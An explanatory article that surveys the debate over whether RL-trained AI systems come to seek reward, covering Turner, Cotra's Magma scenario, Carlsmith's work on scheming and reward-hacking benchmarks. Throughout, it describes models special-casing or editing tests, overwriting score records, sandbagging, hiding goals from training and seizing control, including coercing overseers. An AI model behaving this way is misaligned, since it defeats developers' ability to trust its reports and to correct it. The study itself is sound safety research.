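# Will capable AI trained by reinforcement learning seek reward? The case against Turner and the replies

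## What it means to say that an AI seeks reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains AI systems by scoring what they do. A grader, which may be a human rater, a set of automatic tests or another model, assigns each piece of behaviour a number, called the reward. An algorithm then changes the system's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use RL to make chatbots helpful and, more recently, to make them good at reasoning and programming.

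In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that a system trained with reward need not end up wanting reward. Others, among them Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and researchers at the safety organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research, think a capable system that understands its own training may come to pursue reward anyway, or something close to it. This worries them partly because graders can be flawed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that tries to satisfy its grader has no reason to behave as its developers intend once the grader is mistaken or gone, and that in the extreme case it may try to seize the scoring process.

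### What reward does to a model

RL researchers call the model in training a policy: given a situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word fragment or, in many set-ups, the whole answer. Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that made RL popular for language models, let the policy act, score the result and then apply an update. In its simplest form the update is

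$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ for the reward and $\alpha$ for a small positive step size. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. Reward sets how far the parameters move in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

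Suppose a model has a single parameter, which the logistic function converts into the probability that it answers A rather than B, and that this probability starts at 20%. The gradient of the log-probability of A is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the model answers A, the grader gives a reward of 1 and the step size is 0.5, the parameter rises by 0.4 and the probability of A rises to about 27%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 36%. In both cases, the training code uses the reward to scale the update that makes A more likely, but the reward is not part of the model's input.

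Real algorithms mostly refine the multiplier. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives them all from the same form of equation. REINFORCE, the classic version, subtracts a baseline such as the average score, so that worse-than-average actions become less likely. PPO limits how far one round of updates can shift the policy, and it trains a second network, separate from the policy, to predict scores. Several methods also give every word fragment in an answer the same score, so if the model reasoned in writing first, the update strengthens the steps that helped, the steps that didn't and any stray remark about graders alike.

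Turner quotes a standard textbook that describes RL as learning "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This fairly describes the algorithm, which searches for parameters with high expected reward. It leaves open whether the policy has any aims of its own, and whether maximizing reward is one of them.

### Turner's argument

Turner starts with someone eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which then strengthens whichever thoughts led to the bite. Here those thoughts are about pizza and friends, such as that the shop is nearby, that it will be fun to see everyone, and that a hungry person eats the slice in front of them. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought, and they might over time have come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner therefore accepts that an agent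 can come to seek reward, but he argues that reward does not create thoughts about reward, and that the most direct path to reward-seeking needs an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

Turner extends the argument with the example of a trash-collecting robot. A trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in the can, and each press strengthens the robot's habits of noticing trash, picking it up and binning it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner argues that it would still have no reason to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons and leave the trash on the floor, which is a bad outcome by the standards it has acquired. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes the idea that the robot must crave it much less persuasive.

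He also discusses the theorems which guarantee that certain RL algorithms converge on the reward-maximising policy. He argues that they don't apply to real agents, because no real agent explores every option, and one that tried would soon die. If the theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

Turner makes two claims of very different strength. The first is that reward is not by definition the agent's goal, and the update rule is enough to establish this. The second is a prediction that deep RL agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal", though Turner did expect intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values around reward, as he thinks some people do. The update rule doesn't prove this prediction. The robot leaves the button alone because it came to care about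 trash before it understood the button, and it might act differently if the order were reversed. (Turner has since conceded that language models weaken this part of his case, because they have read about reward before RL begins.) He also denied that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that aim at it.

Turner's essay has a narrower scope than its title suggests. In a September 2023 note, Turner limited it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which do not plan with an explicit model of their environment. A system that searched imagined futures for the one with the most reward would seek reward by design. Turner accepts that this is true of AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, but considers that irrelevant to the systems people actually train. In an earlier correction, from November 2022, Turner withdrew the general claim that policy-gradient reward reinforces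 the computations that came before it. The revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Sam Ringer (2022) makes a similar point more bluntly in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. He compares RL to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever had a biscuit. Ringer thinks this is closer to how RL works than the familiar picture of a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. His practical example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran right. If reward only selects behaviour, this is unsurprising, because "go right" and "go to the coin" had scored equally well in training. On the biscuit picture, the agent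 seems mysteriously to have changed its mind about what it wants.

Ringer then says it should be obvious that any goal the model learns will be something other than reward, because the model never sees reward. This doesn't follow, because people work for a posthumous reputation they will never observe, and a model can know that a grader exists without receiving its scores. Ringer's own restatement of the danger allows for a model with an internal goal "highly correlated" with the score a human overseer would give.

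In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) cites Turner and Ringer and agrees with them that the structure of RL does not settle whether a model will seek reward. But he thinks the hypothesis that it will deserves more weight than they give it.

### What would count as seeking reward

The participants in this debate do not all mean the same thing by "seeking reward". Turner defines a *reward optimizer* by its choices, as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He says an agent can meet this definition with no internal representation of reward.

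Carlsmith builds on Cotra's idea of "playing the training game", in which a model makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its trainers while knowingly disregarding their intent where that earns more reward. This takes situational awareness, meaning that the model understands that it is a model and how its training works. Carlsmith does not require the model to actually go against anyone's intent. For him, the model must explicitly aim at some part of the reward process, like an engineer who works for the performance review rather than to make good widgets. That part could be the sensor readings, the rater's opinion or the number in the database, and models that aim at different parts might behave very differently when given the chance to interfere.

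A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* is a model that values doing well by some part of the reward process for its own sake, within the current episode. The episode is the stretch of time over which training actively pressures the model to care about consequences; training doesn't penalize it for ignoring anything later. A *schemer* plays the training game as a means to later power, for itself or for other AIs. This includes a model that wants as much reward as possible over all time and behaves well now to gain power later. Carlsmith observes that if a takeover would need at least six months, a reward-on-the-episode seeker with a shorter episode has no reason to help with one, and would report other AIs' plans if doing so earned reward.

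Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, use *reward-seeking* for the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Unlike Turner's definition, theirs requires this inner representation. It applies whether the model wants approval as an end or as a means. The grader can be a scorer in training or a monitor after release, and the same model may think about graders when it writes code but hardly at all in ordinary chat. Alex Mallen's even broader term, *fitness-seeker*, covers models that seek reward, influence over their own later behaviour, or some other close cause of being selected by training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* contrasts these with schemers, whose long-term goals concern the later effects of having been selected.

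*Specification gaming* means meeting the letter of a scored task in an unintended way, and a system can do it without any concept of a grader. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an RL agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner complains that people have used "reward hacking" for both specification gaming and *reward optimization*, in which the AI tries to raise the score for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. He counts hardcoding the answers to unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as specification gaming.

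Readers of Turner's post questioned him about the boundary between the reward process and the thing it rewards. One brought up a model that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. Another commenter thought this was not hacking the reward, since the timer is an input to the reward function, much like a camera, though he accepted that there would be edge cases. Carlsmith, too, admits that the boundary quickly gets blurry. The point at which a model interferes is therefore weak evidence of why it does so.

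### One wrong test, five models

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar, where century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. This means 1900 was not a leap year, but the user's test file mistakenly treats it as one. During training, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its code passes every test and 0 otherwise.

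A model that follows the user's intent writes the correct function, lets the test fail, reports the mistake and scores 0. A habitual test-matcher has a strong tendency from earlier training to make tests pass, so it adds a line that returns "true" for 1900, without thinking about who is scoring. A reward-on-the-episode seeker adds the same line because it believes the tests decide its score. A schemer adds it too, because it expects a high score to protect its goals from further training or win it a position of influence. The fifth model ignores the function and overwrites the file that records its score.

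| Model | Response | Reward optimizer? | Reward-on-the-episode seeker? | Reward-seeker? | Specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows intent | Correct code, reports the test | No | No | No | No |
| Habitual test-matcher | Special-cases 1900 | Disputable | No | No | Yes |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Special-cases 1900 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schemer | Special-cases 1900 | Only while reward serves its plan | No | Yes | Yes |
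| Score-editor | Overwrites the record | Yes, if reliable | Only if it values the score itself | Yes, if it acts on a belief about the grader | No |

The "disputable" entry shows a gap in the 2022 definition. The test-matcher took the reward and left the user's task undone, so if it does this reliably, it seems to count as seeking reward, even if it has no concept of reward. The 2025 post closes the gap by classifying such behaviour as specification gaming. That is the fairer reading of what Turner was arguing about, but it means that a model's choices alone no longer determine whether it counts as seeking reward.

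The faulty test has a real counterpart. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the unit tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification, in one variant by changing a single expected value. Any pass then meant that the model had broken the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of the single-change tasks built from SWE-bench, which involve repairs to real software projects, and 2.9% of those built from the shorter puzzles of LiveCodeBench. Some models special-cased the input. Others edited the tests despite instructions not to, made the comparison operator always return "true", or counted calls so as to answer the same question differently the second time. (An edited test file sits awkwardly between the table's special-casing and score-editing rows, since the tests are part of the task and part of the grader.)

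On another set of these tasks, with directly contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by instructing it to stop and explain any flawed test. A reward-seeker might also stop cheating if it read that instruction as a clue to what the grader wants. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the model would do whatever it took to get a passing score.

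In the invented case, the three models that special-case 1900 write the same line of code. If the test is corrected, all four models, including the intent-follower, write a working function. Højmark and colleagues give this overlap as the reason for varying what a model believes about its grader. If the models learn that a reviewer gives full marks for reporting a bad test and none for special-casing, the habitual test-matcher keeps special-casing 1900, while the reward-on-the-episode seeker and the schemer start reporting the error for as long as the reviewer is there.

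Distinguishing a reward-on-the-episode seeker from a schemer takes a different kind of test. Carlsmith proposes making the model an honest offer, in which developers put it in an episode where openly bad behaviour really will earn a high score and give it credible evidence of this. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should take the offer, while a schemer may decide that it has more to lose by revealing its motives. But the model has to believe the offer, which may be hard to achieve if its developers have been trying to deceive it elsewhere.

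## The argument from capability and knowledge of training

If the update rule doesn't determine what goals a model will learn, anyone who expects the model to pursue reward needs a further argument. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) gives an influential one about a model that plans well and knows how its own training works.

### Cotra's scenario

Cotra imagines a company called Magma that wants to automate scientific research. Magma trains a single model, Alex, to predict text and video and then to imitate people working at computers. After that it uses RL on a very wide range of tasks, from proving theorems and writing software to giving business advice. Human judgement supplies much of the reward, though raters may defer to automatic measures such as the score in a game. Magma also tries to reward good conduct, and might give Alex far less for winning a game by cheating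 than for losing it honestly. From here the argument runs as follows:

1. Magma trains Alex with human feedback on diverse tasks.
2. This makes Alex a capable planner that can deal with problems it has never met before.
3. Alex comes to understand its training, including the psychology of the people who rate it.
4. In some training situations, deceit earns more reward than honesty.
5. Training therefore pushes Alex to play the training game.
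6. Once human control weakens, seizing control serves Alex best, whether it wants reward or something else.

Cotra takes the training and the planning ability as given and argues that the rest follows by default. She also makes three simplifying assumptions. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, even ones that could defeat humanity. The second is that scaling up human feedback on diverse tasks, with no change of strategy, is enough to produce models that can do frontier science on their own. The third is that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if all three hold. She finds the scaling assumption plausible enough to take seriously. She adopts the other two to see what would happen without special precautions, not because she believes them.

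Cotra defends the third premise by arguing that Magma could hardly prevent it from being true. A model that automates machine-learning research has to understand machine learning, and raters will want an assistant that knows what it is. She compares Alex to a law-firm associate who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner. Her prediction was bolder in 2022 than it is now. At the time, GPT-3 could not consistently predict text about its own architecture and training.

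The fourth premise rests on the fact that raters make systematic mistakes. Cotra suggests that if the medieval Catholic Church had trained Alex, Alex would have received more reward for keeping quiet about heliocentrism than for reporting it. Magma's engineers presumably have blind spots too. For example, Alex might make a supply chain more efficient day to day but less resilient to rare shortages, and raters would notice only the gain in efficiency.

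Cotra considers the obvious remedies, such as hiring more thoughtful raters, setting traps in which cheating seems to bring more reward, and penalizing bad behaviour that was missed at first. She expects them to work well on the problems developers can see. But she thinks Alex would still play the training game, and the remedies would only change which behaviour gets the most reward. With better raters, Alex would get more reward by exploiting the weaknesses those raters still have. Honesty could match this strategy only if there were no situations left in which Alex could realize that deceit would get more reward, and even then training would not favour honesty.

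In the last step, Magma has huge numbers of copies of Alex do research. They soon work faster than anyone can follow, and the raters fall back on crude signs such as whether profits are rising. If Alex cares about a number in a data centre, it can eventually seize the data centre. If it cares about people entering a high number, it can coerce them, and if it cares about what they believe, it can feed them invented records. If Magma catches and penalizes an early attempt at any of these, Cotra expects Alex to learn to wait longer before trying again.

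### Behaviour or motive

Cotra writes that training pushes Alex to maximize reward. This could mean that training favours behaviour that happens to score well, or that it gives Alex the aim of scoring well. In a note to *Without specific countermeasures* she defines "incentivized" in the behavioural sense, to mean that Alex would get more reward for playing the training game than for acting in other ways. Whether training would find that behaviour is a further question for her, and she believes it would.

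In the comments, Turner asked Cotra why she thought a model would value reward for its own sake, so much that this mainly determined what it did. Cotra replied that she was agnostic about that and that her claim was about behaviour. She wrote that playing the training game "is a filter over models", and that models with very different psychologies could get through it.

This answer implicitly makes an assumption about the model's psychology. By Cotra's definition, a model plays the training game only if it *knowingly* disregards what its trainers intend. A model that flatters people out of habit would pass the same filter without any such knowledge, so the filter by itself doesn't establish that the models that pass it are playing the training game.

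Cotra's argument does not require Alex to want reward, however. She finds it very plausible that Alex would end up with a complicated mix of other motives, and she compares Magma to someone trying to control an advanced alien species by reward and punishment. Whatever the aliens want, they would probably get more of it if humans could no longer alter their minds. She allows that Alex might have learned to want to help people. But such a model would have lost reward whenever it was honest and dishonesty would have scored better. If the wish to help survived training, Alex must have learned to act just as a reward-maximizer would. Many other motives would have produced the same behaviour, so Cotra sees little reason to expect a wish to help in particular.

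Showing that Alex would not want reward therefore doesn't refute her argument. But her fallback also requires Alex's other motives to be strong and to reach far enough into the future to make a coup worthwhile. A model that only wants to finish its current task has little reason to attempt one. Under the second premise, Alex is able to pursue long-term goals, but it may not have any.

### From selection to motive

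The simplest argument from Cotra's premises to a reward-seeking motive is that training selects models for high reward, so it will produce models that aim at reward. Turner replied in his 2022 essay that this inference isn't valid in general, because selecting for something doesn't always produce a creature or model that aims at it. Evolution selected animals for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes), but it did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness. People want food, sex and friends, and many use contraception.

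Cotra uses the same analogy. When she describes an Alex that doesn't seek reward, she points out that selection for fitness gave humans complicated desires for companionship, money and prestige. The two therefore agree that selection for reward need not produce a desire for reward, but they disagree about how reassuring this is.

The analogy may also count against Cotra's fifth premise, since humans don't play evolution's equivalent of the training game either. Hardly anyone has as many children as possible as a means to some other end. But evolution is a weak guide to her case, because people learned about natural selection only in the nineteenth century, and evolution has had very little time to act on what they did with the knowledge. Cotra's model learns about its training while it is still being trained. If it uses that knowledge in ways that lower its score, the next updates work against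 whatever led it to do so.

Turner also argued that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then equally favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things.

This holds as long as reward and the intended goal never come apart, and Cotra's fourth premise is that they do. Say that deceit beats honesty in a fraction $p$ of training episodes, by an average of $g$, and that the two earn the same everywhere else. The expected advantage of playing the training game over being honest is then

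$$\Delta = p \, g$$

per episode. In Turner's example $p$ is zero, so training has nothing to choose between them. If deceit earns an extra 0.5 in 2% of episodes, the advantage is 0.01 per episode, which is small but always points the same way.

Training won't necessarily favour a model that thinks about reward. If all the extra reward comes from flattery, a model that flatters out of habit gets all of it. Habits fall short only when there are many different ways to mislead raters and the model lacks a habit for some of them. Cotra makes a similar point in an appendix to *Without specific countermeasures*, where she discusses making training more varied in the hope that the raters' biases cancel out. She argues that on varied and tricky tasks, asking how to get the most reward in this episode probably works better than following rules of thumb, and that the advantage grows the more often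 the model meets something new. This looks like the most promising argument that selecting for high reward would produce a model motivated by reward.

Even so, training can only strengthen what a model actually does. One critic of the selection argument imagined a StarCraft-playing agent that would receive a million points through a glitch if it performed 300 exact actions in a row. The agent would practically never perform that sequence by chance, so the algorithm would never reinforce it. A capable planner might work out the sequence in advance, but it would look for it only if it were already interested in reward. The argument therefore needs a source for the model's first thoughts about reward, and Cotra suggests that they may come from what the model read before RL began.

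A commenter called Not Relevant doubted that the pressure would matter much once a model had learned reliable ways of pleasing people. Cotra replied that in basically every complex episode, a model could do a little better by thinking explicitly about reward and being slightly less than forthright. The commenter found this fairly convincing, but still wondered whether training would turn all of the model's aims into reward-seeking or only add reward as another aim.

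Turner's remaining reply is that an agent with other goals would avoid rewiring itself to want reward, as the trash-collecting robot avoids the button. He thinks this holds for most goals, so training will settle on a goal that used to accompany reward before it reaches reward itself. In his exchange with Cotra, he pointed to neuroscientists, who know that stimulating the brain directly produces more reward but don't do this to themselves.

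According to a footnote in the essay, Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape it, argued that the AI would probably still want control of the button, if only to stop its values from changing in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope classed this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking. The distinction may not matter much for Magma, since Cotra's sixth premise predicts an AI that takes the button to protect its values.

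Turner's reply also applies better to the button than to the behaviour Cotra worries about. A robot can recognize a button and avoid it. A slightly flattering answer is harder to tell from a good one, and the update that follows it changes the model whether or not the model would have approved. If the model foresees the change and wants to keep its goals, it has a reason to score well so that training doesn't change them, which is how a schemer would reason.

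### Carlsmith's reasons and the limit to the episode

Carlsmith has two reasons for giving reward-seeking more weight than Turner does. One is that goals close to reward lead to rewarded behaviour, especially in a model that understands its situation. The other is that developers can catch goals that easily diverge from reward. If a model has learned to follow its curiosity, they can put it in a situation where curiosity leads to a low score and penalize the curious behaviour. If it earned reward for collecting gold coins and came to want gold things in general, they can offer it a gold cupcake that is easier to reach than the coins.

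Developers might catch such goals by adding more red objects, which partly answers Turner's example. But they have to think of the right test, and a model that wants exactly what they reward will pass every test. Carlsmith calls this model a "training saint", and complains that Cotra's definition of the training game does not clearly distinguish it from a model that cares about the scoring. His two reasons narrow the possible goals to those close to reward, but they distinguish wanting the coins from wanting the score only where the scoring goes wrong.

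He also thinks people too quickly infer that a model that wants the reward that training pressures it to get will want reward over all time, and he cites Cotra's discussion as unclear on this point. In her scenario, Magma's RL adds up reward only to the end of the current episode, yet after the takeover Alex secures high rewards indefinitely. If Alex had learned to want only reward within the episode, those later rewards would give it no reason to join a coup.

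How much protection this gives depends on how far ahead training actually pushes a model to look, which can be beyond the single game or conversation that developers call an episode. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested agents on a choice like taking one point for themselves each day or giving ten points to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient agents learned to take the immediate reward. Some agents trained by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was set to ignore rewards on later days.

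Developers can also extend the episode by revising old scores. In the comments on her post, Cotra expects them to do this routinely because later information makes for better scores. Carl Shulman pointed out there that a model trained this way might fear that other AIs would take over without its help and lower its past rewards as punishment. Carlsmith similarly warns that if a model wants a number in a database never to change, it has a reason to hold on to power for as long as the database exists.

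Where the limit does hold, it makes a reward-seeking model easier to detect. Carlsmith calls open offers of reward for bad behaviour "honest tests", in contrast to traps, which try to fool a model into revealing its motives. Developers might also let a model manipulate every part of the process that scores it and see whether it awards itself full marks. They know what to offer a reward-on-the-episode seeker, but they have to guess what a schemer wants. They could offer a schemer free use of a secure computing cluster, for example, but it might want something a cluster can't provide.

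Reward-on-the-episode seekers and schemers may also differ in whether they hide their abilities. Suppose developers want to know whether a model can hack a particular computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. They can easily check the result, so a reward-on-the-episode seeker has a strong incentive to try its best, while a schemer might fail on purpose. On work that is hard to check, Carlsmith expects the reward-seeker's output to resemble buggy software written to impress a naive supervisor. A schemer's might be closer to software written to embezzle from the company. He concedes that the risk of discovery may deter schemers from trying this, which would make them behave more like reward-on-the-episode seekers.

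Carlsmith's subjective probability of scheming is about 25%. He assumes a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals and situational awareness, trained by ordinary methods on varied, long real-world tasks. Scheming here means performing well in training in substantial part to gain power for itself or other AIs. The 25% excludes models that value reward on the episode for its own sake, so it isn't an estimate of reward-seeking in general.

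A tentative estimate from 2026 assumes that a near-future model values reward for its own sake. On that assumption, it gives a 55% chance that the model wants reward only in the current episode, a 25% chance that it wants reward beyond the episode and hides this during training so that training won't change it, and a 20% chance that it wants reward beyond the episode but doesn't guard the goal. The estimate doesn't include the probability that a model will value reward for its own sake in the first place.

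The estimate is based on the close similarity between the narrower and wider motives, since a small shift in what a model regards as itself might turn one into the other. Contact between episodes favours the narrower motive. In one method, developers train a model to confess in a separate episode to whatever it did in the main one. A model that cares about both episodes may hide its cheating and lose the reward for confessing, and training then pushes it towards caring only about the current episode. This pressure disappears if training keeps episodes apart. Testing before release may favour models that guard their wider goal, because they have a stake in being deployed and will try to pass.

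## How training could make reward a goal

In a 2022 essay, Turner asked people who expected models to want reward to explain how training would cause this. His critics have since proposed several mechanisms, and Turner now accepts part of one. Each proposal has to explain where a model's first thoughts about reward come from and why training would strengthen them more than other ways of getting the same score.

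### What a language model knows before RL

Turner's original case relied partly on the order of events. He reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in RL, when the system would not yet know what reward was. People seem to fit this pattern, since they come to value their friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. In his 2025 post, Turner withdrew this argument. A language model has read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before RL begins. If a thought about reward comes up on the way to a high-scoring answer, RL can strengthen it like any other thought. (In 2022 he had warned that he hadn't yet tried to analyse what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model.)

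Turner gives two other reasons for thinking reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. First, a model may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward, and it may act this out if it thinks of itself as a smart AI. Second, language models have turned out to be much easier to steer than he expected, so developers could probably make one prioritize reward just by telling it to. He suggests they could make this priority last by asking the model to maximize its numerical reward while it generates answers, then training it on those answers, perhaps with the request left out.

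Of these reasons, only the model's prior knowledge of reward makes it more likely that ordinary RL would be enough by itself to produce a reward optimizer, and Turner still predicts that it won't be. The recipe requires a developer who wants a reward optimizer, and the stereotype could produce one even if RL added little. Knowing about reward also doesn't favour it over everything else the model has read about, such as honest assistants and proud craftsmen, because RL can strengthen thoughts of those kinds too.

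### A planner inside the policy

Turner limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not plan. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that such a method can still produce a network that plans, and that this inner planner may pursue reward. (*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post asking for proofs or experiments on the matter, takes Branwen's view to be that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms.)

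In Branwen's example, there are two levers, and only the left one pays out. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then stops training and moves the payout to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one. Suppose the experimenter uses the same algorithm to train a network that has memory and sees a record of its past rewards, and moves the payout from time to time during training. When the payout moves after training, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its parameters are frozen, because it has learned a procedure for working out which lever pays.

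So a simple training algorithm doesn't rule out a trained model that pursues reward. The example applies less well to language models, which usually don't see their scores, though a coding agent that runs tests or reads marking instructions has a partial substitute. The lever-puller follows the payouts in its input, and keeps doing so after training ends and it is no longer being updated. The example doesn't show whether it would prefer the number used for training to the payouts it can see if the two differed.

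Branwen also points out that training can replace planning with simpler rules. Planning takes computation, and a fixed habit does just as well where the right action never changes. Even when the payout moves, a short rule that switches levers after enough failures could replace the larger network with very little computation. An inner planner is most useful in training that keeps presenting new situations.

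### Which goal settles first

A model may already have settled on other goals by the time it can plan for reward. Discussing Cotra's scenario, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he expected reward to be a hard goal to learn, because it is abstract and does not appear in the text or video that a model takes in. Enough training might eventually teach a model this goal, but perhaps only after AIs had become superhuman. He compared this to people, who care about the pleasure and pain they feel but hardly at all about the wiring of their reward centres.

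Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was not persuaded. He thought a better comparison was the wish to leave a legacy after death, because models, unlike evolving humans, will understand what training selects them for. He also described a chain in which the model does the task, people believe it did, it receives high reward, and training updates it. Because human evaluations are repeatedly wrong, he argued, a model that cares only about the task will score worse than one that cares about the evaluations. Christiano gave roughly even odds that training would find such a model before AIs made human alignment research obsolete. He conceded that a mixture of rules of thumb might score nearly as well as a model that optimized for reward.

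Ngo then narrowed his claim. He found it plausible that a model would pursue reward within the episode as a goal, or pursue reward as a means to some other long-term goal. He doubted that a model would come to pursue long-run reward for its own sake. A model's basic goals should change slowly as it learns new facts, while its strategies can change at once, so a model that works out how reward operates can adopt reward as a strategy sooner than as a goal. If that is right, a model that settles on other goals first is less likely to become a reward-on-the-episode seeker, but it could still become a schemer.

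Two pieces of work from 2026 make the advantage of an early start more precise. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy $i$ has weight $w_i$, the probability that the model follows it, and earns an average reward $r_i$, so the model's expected reward is

$$J = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

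A softmax function converts one adjustable parameter per policy into the weights. Training changes each parameter at the rate $w_i (r_i - J)$, the policy's current weight times its advantage over the average. The weight of every policy that earns less than the best one eventually goes to zero. If two policies tie for best, they have the same advantage, but the one that starts with more weight gets larger updates, so its lead keeps growing.

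Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* applies the same mathematics to motives. An aligned motive and a misaligned one both lead the model to complete the training task, so they receive the same reward, and whichever was more common when RL began comes to dominate. In the simulations, the runs look identical on the training task and differ only outside it.

Barzdukas and colleagues also demonstrated this in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then ran RL only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions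 differed only in their labels. RL had selected one of the model's existing policies, along with everything else that policy did. But Barzdukas and colleagues created the two characters deliberately, and an ordinary model's motives may not be so clearly separated.

The head start matters less when one motive scores better. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work earns 0.8 on average, because some tasks are too hard for the model, while a hack that always works earns 1. If the two are equally common at the start, the model learns to hack. If hacking starts out rare enough, the model first learns to work honestly, but switches to the hack with enough further training. Real RL estimates its updates from small samples of answers, and in simulations that do the same, a few lucky hacks early on can lead the model to hack even when honest work has the head start. A well-behaved model could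 therefore resist reward-seeking for a whole training run, but if reward-seeking earns more, the simulation implies that it resists only because training stops in time. Cotra's fourth premise is that reward-seeking does earn more.

### The behavioral selection model

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research combined these considerations in a framework they call the behavioral selection model. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are any computations inside the AI that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how much it affects those actions. To predict which patterns will matter after training, Mallen and Shlegeris look for those that lead to actions that increase the patterns' own influence.

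Mallen and Shlegeris answer this with a causal graph. In their example, a coding agent gets reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. The agent's actions affect the tests and the reward model's score, which determine the reward. High reward strengthens the patterns behind the actions, which gives those patterns influence after deployment. That influence has long-term effects, such as power for the agent or, in a stock example, more paperclips.

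Motives aimed at several different points in this graph can have the highest possible fitness, meaning that no other motive contributes more to its own selection. Fitness-seekers aim at influence after deployment or one of its close causes, and schemers aim at the long-term effects of that influence. A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing correct tests, passing mistaken tests and writing what the reward model scores highly. If these motives have the right weights, the agent gets full reward without caring about reward itself. An agent that wants to pass only correct tests will get less reward, as will one that follows the developers' intentions when the scoring departs from them.

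Training strengthens some motives only as long as the agent's options are limited. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where developers record its rewards. If it can raise the number only by passing tests, training will strengthen this motive. But once the agent learns to edit the log without changing the reward that the algorithm uses, training will stop strengthening the motive.

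Since fitness doesn't distinguish between these candidates, Mallen looks at what else might favour one of them. Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which may make schemers more likely, though one commenter objected that counting goals means little without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. Schemers also have to reason from their long-term goal to the need for reward. If that reasoning never changes what they do in training, it may disappear and leave only the desire for reward. Narrow habits are quicker still, because they need no reasoning about the grader. Mallen doesn't expect real models to be perfectly fit, since many probably finish RL without ever trying hacks that would have raised their scores.

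Whether training produces a kludge or a single general motive may depend on how varied the training is. Like Cotra, Mallen expects habits to fall short on new kinds of task. Each new kind strengthens any pattern of acting on knowledge of what would score well, while a narrow habit is strengthened only where it applies. Mallen compares this to how language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorizing each passage. But varied tasks may still be scored in the same few ways. If developers use one reward model and a set of tests for everything, the agent might need only one motive for satisfying the reward model and another for passing the tests, and a kludge could earn full reward across thousands of different tasks.

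The framework has important limits. It leaves out what happens when AIs reflect on their own motives, which Mallen thinks might matter more than anything in the graph. He has since said he wished he had stressed this limit more. The framework also deals poorly with cases where early accidents shape later training. For example, an agent penalized for a crude hack at the start may never try the subtle version that would have worked.

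### Other goals as fit as reward

Even if training favours a simple, general motive closely tied to what it selects for, that motive need not be reward. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also find closely related motives plausible, for the same reasons. Like reward-seeking, he says, they are single goals that work across all of training and don't require the extra reasoning that a schemer needs.

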